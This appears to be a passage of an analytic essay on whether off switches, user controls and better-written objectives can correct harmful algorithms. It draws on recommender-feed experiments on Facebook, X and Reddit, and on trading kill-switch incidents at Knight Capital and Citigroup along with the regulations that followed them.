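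Simulated users can also be built to recover. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model a recommender that gains from engagement and pays a penalty for polarisation and for moving opinions away from where they would otherwise settle. With a single weight of each kind, their condition for a well-behaved system is

d + p > e² ÷ 4x

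where d is the weight on drift, p on polarisation, e on engagement and x on pushing recommendations too hard. If x is 1 and e is 2, the two penalties must add up to more than 1. Doubling the weight on engagement raises that to 4. If engagement counts for too much, opinions in the model can grow ever more extreme. But if the recommendations stop, opinions go back to where they would have been, because the model ties each user to fixed inner beliefs. An off switch would undo everything, given time.

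### Switching off Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms

The largest test of switching off a recommender for real users took place around the 2020 US election. For three months, from late September to late December, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly moved some consenting users to a chronological feed and left the rest on the usual one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

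The switch led participants to spend substantially less time on the platforms and more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them moved from one recommender to another. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

Guess and colleagues found that three months without the algorithm had no significant effect on users' polarisation over issues, affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other party) or political knowledge. The algorithm may never have affected these things, or three months may have been too short to reverse its effects. The experiment cannot show which, because everyone in it had already been using the platforms.

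The algorithm also changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, report that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate set of Meta data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in that period. The surge in election rumours makes the exact effect of the changes hard to isolate, but the study probably compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that limited misinformation more than usual. It is therefore a poor guide to how switching off the normal algorithm would affect people's exposure to misinformation.

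A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed for 23,377 users but cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more content from the other side and less uvicil language, but eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, did not measurably change. This is some evidence against the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation that opposing views harden people's own, although their recommender showed those views in a much higher concentration.

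### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, and 4,965 completed the study. Beforehand, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% the chronological one, so some people changed feeds and others kept the one they had.

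| At the end of the study | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed on algorithm | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

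Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction on all three political questions. The shift was a small but statistically significant 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off had no significant effect on any measure in the table, and the index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations. The switching-off comparison had three times as many participants, so a shortage of participants does not explain the lack of a significant effect. Neither change affected party allegiance or affective polarisation, although other researchers have changed affective polarisation by re-ranking posts.

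Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. People who were switched to it began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so those activists' posts would still appear after the algorithm was switched off. The researchers checked this by collecting the chronological feeds of a smaller group. The feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting.

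Leaving a platform can have effects that switching to a chronological feed does not, perhaps because leaving removes the followed accounts along with the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised.

If the explanation is right, switching to a chronological feed doesn't fully undo the ranked feed's effects. A better off switch would list the accounts a user followed because of the ranked feed and offer to unfollow them. Many users would keep some of the accounts, and they might be right to, since finding new people to follow is one reason to use a recommender.

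The evidence for lasting effects is indirect, because the experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The people who had it switched on had earlier chosen to avoid it. They were slightly older and better educated than the rest, and adjusting for such differences did not change the result. But they may also have been more independent-minded or have reacted more strongly to unfamiliar posts, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

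The results lend little support to Russell's account of how manipulation arises. X's algorithm changed what people thought and whom they followed, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it had learned to do so because this led to more clicks later. Whether it had learned this makes no difference, however, to someone hoping to undo the change.

### Can the person in charge still judge?

In the X experiment, 82% of the people who had the algorithm switched on used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their life satisfaction did not change significantly. A reviewer who tracked only usage and well-being would have had no reason to intervene, even though people's views on a war and a criminal investigation had shifted.

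Users' approval of the change is a poor test of whether they changed their minds for good reasons. Someone who now thinks the investigations of Trump are unacceptable will probably regard the posts that persuaded her as informative, though she might have called them propaganda before the study. She may still have had good reasons to change her mind, so the shift is not necessarily a harm.

One way to address this is to give weight to what users wanted before the feed could influence them, as Carroll and colleagues do with initial tastes. A platform could ask new users what they hope to get from the feed and show them their answers a year later. Giving those early wishes too much weight would hold people to tastes they have outgrown. The approach also fails for anyone whose "initial" tastes came from an earlier version of the same feed.

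Another option is to rely on reviewers who do not use the feed, such as auditors who work from records of what it showed. The feed is less likely to have changed their tastes, but it may still influence them through people they know who use it. They also know less about what any particular user values.

### What happens over years

Seven weeks and three months are short compared with the years many people spend on these platforms. The table suggests that the effect on X levels off, since after seven weeks people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. But those two groups differed from the start, and a single survey at the end can't show whether the effect was still growing. If it kept growing at the same rate, the shift of 0.12 standard deviations would reach about 0.9 in a year, which would be very large.

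Experiments on individuals also miss changes that affect everyone. Participants in the study by Guess and colleagues had friends who still used the ranked feed, which continued to influence what those friends posted. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* raises the possibility that ranking also affects attitudes indirectly, by rewarding people for posting certain things. If years of ranking have taught politicians and activists to write angrier posts, a user who switches to a chronological feed will still see those posts. The same study found that posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm made readers feel worse about their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did, but it measured those feelings straight after each post, so it doesn't show whether they last.

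To find out whether the effects wear off, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for a random group of people, switch it off for half of them, and then survey everyone and track the accounts they follow for a year or more. Platforms are in the best position to do this. Twitter kept a test group off its ranked feed for years, and regular surveys of that group could have shown what long exposure did to everyone else.

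## Do better-written objectives work better than control in recommenders?

Switching to a chronological feed did not measurably change how people felt about the other party in experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. In two large trials, changing the ranking criteria did shift those feelings, though only slightly. These trials are the best evidence for improving the objective instead of giving users more control.

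### Chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a platform would misread what its users want even if it cared only about their welfare. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. With a bowl of salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

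Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and takes the reflective self's judgment as what she really wants. She goes through a feed one item at a time. After each item there is a probability p, which they call moreishness, that she carries on by impulse without considering whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and q is the probability that it still wants more after any given item. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits at all, the expected results are

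value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

items per session = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session she wants. The second covers the part after she has had enough, which makes the session longer and worse. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items on average.

| Feed | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
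| No moreishness | 5 | 5 |
| p = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| p = 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| p = 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| No moreishness, but more lasting interest (q = 0.9) | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds produce sessions of the same length, but one is worth 10 to her and the other nothing. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is highest at exactly the point where the user's benefit reaches zero. Engagement climbs steadily up to that point, then collapses because she stops visiting.

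Content that is hard to put down can also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.08 for each 0.1 of moreishness, her benefit increases from 5 to 6 as sessions lengthen from five items to six. It then falls, reaching zero at about 13.6 items. Benefit also rises and then falls in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender.

Training recommenders to predict behaviour may make the problem worse. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that impulsive reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are faster, more frequent and more alike from person to person, so such systems will learn them best. Lerman draws this from existing research and does not test it.

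The model also raises a problem for user controls. Someone scrolling on impulse is not considering whether to leave, and presumably isn't looking for a settings menu either. Her reflective self can always stay away, but she would then miss the five items she wanted. A pause after each video might serve her better. If it lowered p from 0.8 to 0.5, her session would be worth 4 instead of 1, with the same videos and the same ranker.

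### Asking people what they want

An owner could replace engagement as a recommender's objective with people's own answers about what they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli and colleagues tried this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They mixed the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

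Readers said they wanted the tweets in the ranked feed only slightly more than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations). For political tweets, they said they wanted the ranked feed's selection less (by 0.18). Those political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75) and made readers angrier (0.37). Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, so for political tweets, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

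The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked feed. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This feed also did not significantly improve readers' feelings about their opponents compared with the ranked feed, whereas the chronological feed did. On that measure, the chronological setting Twitter already offered may have worked better than a feed built from people's stated preferences.

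The researchers could fix this by adding a second goal. When two tweets had the same rating, they chose the one without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better or worse.

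People's approval of a feed is also a weak test of its accuracy. In an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, personalised engagement ranking led to less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any other ranking tested. Participants still rated those feeds as more "insightful". An objective based on satisfaction surveys could therefore favour the feed that misinformed them most.

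### From clicks to surveys at YouTube and Meta

YouTube has replaced its objective more than once. In 2011 it optimised for clicks and views, as a member of its staff recalls in Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*. This rewarded videos that attracted clicks, even if viewers soon abandoned them. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* describes how the company began to favour videos that people watch. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's later account, but the company kept the change.

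Watch time was also a flawed objective, since people sometimes stayed up late watching videos they later regretted. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos and counting the time they considered valuable. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, the director, Beaupré, says no single metric is a good indicator of value, and gives the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes.

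Each revision dealt with a fault that the previous measure could not detect. However, these are the company's own accounts, and they contain no figures on whether viewers became better off.

Meta asks random Facebook Reels users "How well does this video match your interests?" and has them answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). A model trained on the answers then helps rank videos for everyone. Social Media Today reports that the match between recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) credits the model with raising engagement, retention and satisfaction.

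A survey question about one video measures something close to v in Kleinberg's model, but not p. Someone could rate every gardening video five out of five and still wish she had stopped watching an hour earlier. The survey can therefore correct a feed that shows her bad videos, but not one that keeps her watching good videos for too long.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg cited research which found that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected people to spend less time on the platform. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), in the Wall Street Journal, describes internal documents that show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined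 through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually leave.

Facebook measured its success with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

It multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

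If we ignore the multipliers and suppose that every comment is significant and every share includes text, the clinic note from the ranking example scores 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.30, or 1.10, under the new formula. The angry claim scores 0.08 + 3.00 + 1.20, or 4.28. That is almost four times the note's score, compared with about twice under the simpler formula. The new formula counts a comment as 30 times as meaningful as a like, even if the comment is furious. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents were especially good at attracting comments and reactions, above all angry ones.

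The change had some of the intended effects. Time on the platform fell, the decline in comments slowed, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had dropped. The head of BuzzFeed complained that divisive material was spreading while articles on animals and self-care struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to shift its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Facebook's researchers found that false, toxic and violent content was unusually common among reshares.

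One of several repairs that staff proposed was to reduce "downstream MSI", a bonus for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change, but Zuckerberg declined to do so broadly. By Stepanov's account, he was open to testing but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He was judging the repair by the same objective that staff thought was faulty. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

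The "angry" emoji had a similar history. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. A longer extract in Machine Learning Times, *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, also reports an employee's warning that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, company data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

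Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and finally set it to zero, years after the first warning. Users then received less misinformation and less graphic violence, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022). The change had no effect on engagement, according to the blog post *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, which summarises the Post's reporting.

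### Demoting hostile posts on X

Outside researchers have since found a way to test new objectives without the platform's permission. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in the summer of 2024 that gave American X users a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed and reordered it before they saw it. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

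A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and about one post in ten met that threshold. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

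On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both shifts are still small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Anger and sadness also fell when people saw fewer hostile posts, but only in surveys inside the feed, and the difference had disappeared by the end. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasts.

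The early version reported no significant effect on engagement, but accounts of the Science paper differ. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. An owner could reasonably expect a small loss.

### Bridging and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

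Bridging-based ranking favours posts that opposed groups both approve of. A simple version could score each post by its approval rate in the group that likes it less. Suppose 60% of one party and 5% of the other approve of a political attack, while 30% and 25% approve of a post about road repairs. The attack has the higher average approval, 32.5% against 27.5%, but the road post has the higher bridging score, 25% against 5%.

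In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested bridging and related ideas on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X or Reddit. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. A browser extension gave each person either the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

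| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
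| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. Together the rankers reduced it by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Diverse Approval, the arm closest to bridging as its proponents define it, had no significant effect. Raising constructive posts significantly reduced polarisation only in the version that also lowered hostile ones, although the two versions did not differ significantly.

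Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. So X's own ranking was not the best available even for keeping people on the site, at least on desktop computers. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance, and only polarisation, experience and time showed significant effects. Well-being, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Even the ranker that added news did not increase people's knowledge of the news. With ten outcomes, one result just under the usual significance threshold could be due to chance, but Piccardi's similar finding makes that less likely for polarisation.

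### Editorial targets for a trained ranker

A newspaper may care less about polarisation than about the mix of stories it recommends. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, offer a way to add such a goal to a ranker that already predicts clicks. Editors set a target share for each category, and the system adjusts every article's probability:

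new probability ∝ old probability × (target share ÷ current share)

Suppose entertainment has 40% of the ranker's total probability and news has 20%, and the editors want 30% for each. An entertainment article with a probability of 6% drops to 4.5%, and a news article with 4% rises to 6%. The system then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The news article now ranks above the entertainment article. A separate setting blends the old probabilities with the new ones, so editors can apply the target partially.

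The researchers tested this on records from Ekstra Bladet, a Danish newspaper. When the target was the mix of articles that editors had made available, the ranker became slightly better at predicting what readers clicked on. A target of equal shares for every category generally made its predictions worse. The method moved the overall mix towards the editors' target, but did little for the average individual reader. By the researchers' measure, the top ten recommendations' distance from the target fell from 3.80 to 3.42 at best, while an older, slower method reached 0.50. The test used past clicks, so we don't yet know how readers would respond.

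The editors can change the target without retraining the ranker, so a mistaken objective is easier to correct. This helps even people who expect every target to need revision.

### What produced the gains

At YouTube and Facebook, better objectives came from people who noticed a fault in the old one and had the authority to change it. Facebook's 2018 formula is the strongest evidence against relying on a better-written objective. The company had research on well-being, a stated aim of improving it and enormous amounts of data, yet within months users were reporting worse feeds. Facebook later undid some of the damage by reducing weights in the formula. Its staff had already found the fault and tested a fix, so management caused the delay.

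In the browser trials, by contrast, the new ranking itself produced the gain. Participants did not have to notice anything or press a button, and 74% of those in Piccardi's trial reported no effect on their experience of X. Control still played a part, because the extension overrode the platform's ranker and participants could remove it. Without that override, the researchers would have needed the companies' consent to try their objectives.

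None of these trials compares the two remedies directly. Stray and colleagues had no group that used a chronological feed or received better buttons, and the chronological experiments had no group with a new objective. Milli and colleagues compared a chronological feed with one based on users' stated wishes, but they used only about twenty tweets per person and measured immediate reactions. Across separate studies, re-ranking has had better results on affective polarisation. That comparison is loose because the platforms, years and participants differed, and even a large experiment could fail to detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations.

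Better objectives have a clear advantage where a harm is already known and a classifier can recognise it in a single post. They also reach people who would never use a control. A user who enjoys attacks on the opposing political party has no reason to hide them, and in Milli's study a feed built from users' wishes kept those attacks. Demoting such attacks for everyone also protects the people they target, even if those people don't use the platform.

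Better-written objectives have a much smaller advantage over user control for harms that build up over a session or that nobody has thought to measure. A classifier that examines one video at a time cannot detect that it is the user's fortieth that evening. A limit the user sets in advance could help regardless of what she is watching.

Publishers may also learn to exploit a new objective. The trials changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so politicians and news sites had no reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect that wider use would encourage more constructive posts and increase the benefit. That is possible, but the Polish party responded to Facebook's formula by writing more negative posts. Under a bridging formula, a party could phrase its attacks in language a classifier rates as compassionate. The ranker would score those posts highly until someone noticed and changed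 the formula.

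## Does an off switch protect a trading firm from its own algorithm?

Trading firms have a strong reason to install a kill switch, because a faulty trading program can cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars in a morning. A bad ranking formula, by contrast, can stay in use for years without endangering the company that owns it. The kill switch cancels open orders but does not reverse completed trades. The firm still owns the shares the program bought and still has to deliver any shares the program sold without owning them.

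### What a stop leaves behind

Suppose a faulty program buys $10 million of unwanted shares every minute. After someone stops it, the firm has to sell the shares, and large sales push the price down. Suppose selling $30 million of shares costs 0.1% of their value, and the percentage rises in proportion to the amount sold.

| Time until the stop | Unwanted shares | Cost of selling, % | Cost of selling, $ |
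|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $30 million | 0.1% | $30,000 |
| 10 minutes | $100 million | 0.33% | $333,000 |
| 30 minutes | $300 million | 1% | $3 million |

If the firm takes ten times as long to stop the program, the mistake costs a hundred times as much. The market may also fall before the firm finishes selling.

Stopping a program that is working correctly can cost money too. Suppose a program is buying $200 million of shares while selling the same amount of index futures, contracts that gain value for the seller when the market falls. A trader mistakes this for a fault and stops the program after it has bought $120 million of shares and sold $20 million of futures. The firm now holds $100 million of shares with no futures to offset them, and a 2% fall in the market would cost it $2 million. The trader could sell the missing futures by hand, but only if they knew what the program had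 already done and had another way to trade.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. A separate article requires them to plan how they will manage the positions that remain, and to be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market.

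### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight's trouble began in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

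The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to track when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had activated it. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

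On 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg on. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

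These positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held them, but had not linked it to any system that could block orders. At that rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up. But their monitoring tool did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

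The technology team looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Reverting to the previous version is often sensible when a fault appears just after an update, but this previous version contained Power Peg. Flagged orders were still arriving, so the old function began to run on those servers too.

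This was a software fault, not a wrong objective. Knight wanted the program to fill each customer's order and then stop, and rewriting that goal would not have helped. The episode is still useful evidence about override, because nothing in the program resisted a shutdown. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no procedures to guide them in a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They could have disconnected it knowing only that something was badly wrong, which was apparent soon after the opening. Repairing it required them to know the cause, which they guessed incorrectly.

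Cancelling open orders would not have been enough, because the program would have sent more. Knight had to block new orders, which would have delayed customers whose orders the other seven servers were handling correctly. A firm that has not decided in advance when to accept such delays will probably spend the first few minutes of a malfunction arguing about it.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

In Citigroup's case, the program worked but a London trader using it made a mistake. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. This created a set of orders worth $444 billion, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

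The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by their price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

A warning box then opened with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest concerned soft blocks, all of which the trader overrode with a single click, without scrolling down. A second box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

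| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them before they left the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| No check stopped them before the trader cancelled everything | 42 | $24.6 billion |

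The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes and lost $48 million. It would have sold far more if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spreads its orders over the day. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a slower system gives a reviewer more time to act.

The people whose job was to review the trading missed the error. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within a few seconds but did not pass them on. When European share prices fell, the desk phoned other traders at the bank and checked the news to find out why. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK banks, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that a second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

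The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when a separate risk system showed a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. Cancelling the order took several attempts, the last of which succeeded at 9:10:30. At the average rate of selling, those three and a half minutes added about $350 million to the sales.

The bank had an override, since the trader could have cancelled everything at the first warning box. The checks that the trader couldn't dismiss worked best. A machine that deferred to its user would have tried to sell all $444 billion. People still stopped most of the sale, but they did so in advance, by setting the limits. I think this is the best argument for using fixed limits rather than approving each order, which would also add delay.

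Such limits need upkeep, however. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a set of orders since 2013. The London desk had none, and the FCA concluded that one would have prevented the incident. London had a hard block on each order, but its $2 billion limit was more than 30 times the value of everything the trader meant to sell. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

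Before the incident, the PRA had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018, and the bank's own auditors had found weaknesses in them. The two regulators fined the bank a total of about £62 million. Within two weeks of the incident, the bank had added the missing block on total value, cut the limit on individual orders to $250 million and restored the 5% threshold.

### Who can change the model?

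Knight's technician and Citigroup's trader made honest mistakes, but a firm also has to guard against people who change a trading system on purpose. The SEC, which took action against the investment firm Two Sigma in January 2025, has accused Wu, a model developer at the firm, of doing so for higher pay. FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* reports that between November 2021 and August 2023, Wu allegedly made secret changes to at least 14 models that the firm used to invest clients' money, and told the firm that the models were producing unique forecasts.

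A kill switch is of little use against changes like these, because nothing happens that would prompt anyone to press it. Suppose that altering a model costs a fund 0.02% a day, or about 5% a year, and that the fund's returns normally vary by 1% a day. The loss would stand out from ordinary luck, by the usual standard of two standard errors, only after

(2 × 1 ÷ 0.02)² = 10,000 trading days

or about 40 years. If the firm kept running the approved model alongside the altered one, and the difference between their returns varied by only 0.1% a day, the same test would take 100 trading days. A record of who had changed the model could reveal the problem on the first day.

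RTS 6 contains safeguards of this kind. The firms it covers must record when someone changed their trading software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. A person chosen by senior management must review any material change beforehand, and firms must limit how many people have critical access to their systems. The SEC pointed out that a second person checking the installation might also have saved Knight.

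An engineer who can rewrite a system's objective without anyone's approval can fix a bad objective quickly, but can also replace a good one for personal benefit.

### What the rules require

The 2010 US market access rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers with access to exchanges to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them.

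The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order-splitting program itself malfunctioned. In March 2012, less than five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed the certificate without noticing a drafting error, which meant that the document certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule. Knight, which had already lost $460 million from the failure, agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

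Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The EU's rules are more specific about stopping an algorithm. A firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order, which Knight's staff could not do quickly. An algorithm that has repeated a strategy a set number of times must shut off automatically until a designated person turns it back on. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds, so an automatic cut-off is more useful than an alert against a fault that fast.

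*Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, covers whether a firm must build a single button that cancels every order in every type of asset. ESMA describes the required result, which is that the firm can withdraw any or all of its orders from any or all exchanges at once. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a firm whose own systems fail can ask the exchange to cancel its orders.

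Britain applies its own version of RTS 6. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But some had not clearly recorded who was responsible for those controls, and some compliance staff did not understand the controls well. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA required two firms to give formal assurances of improvement, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

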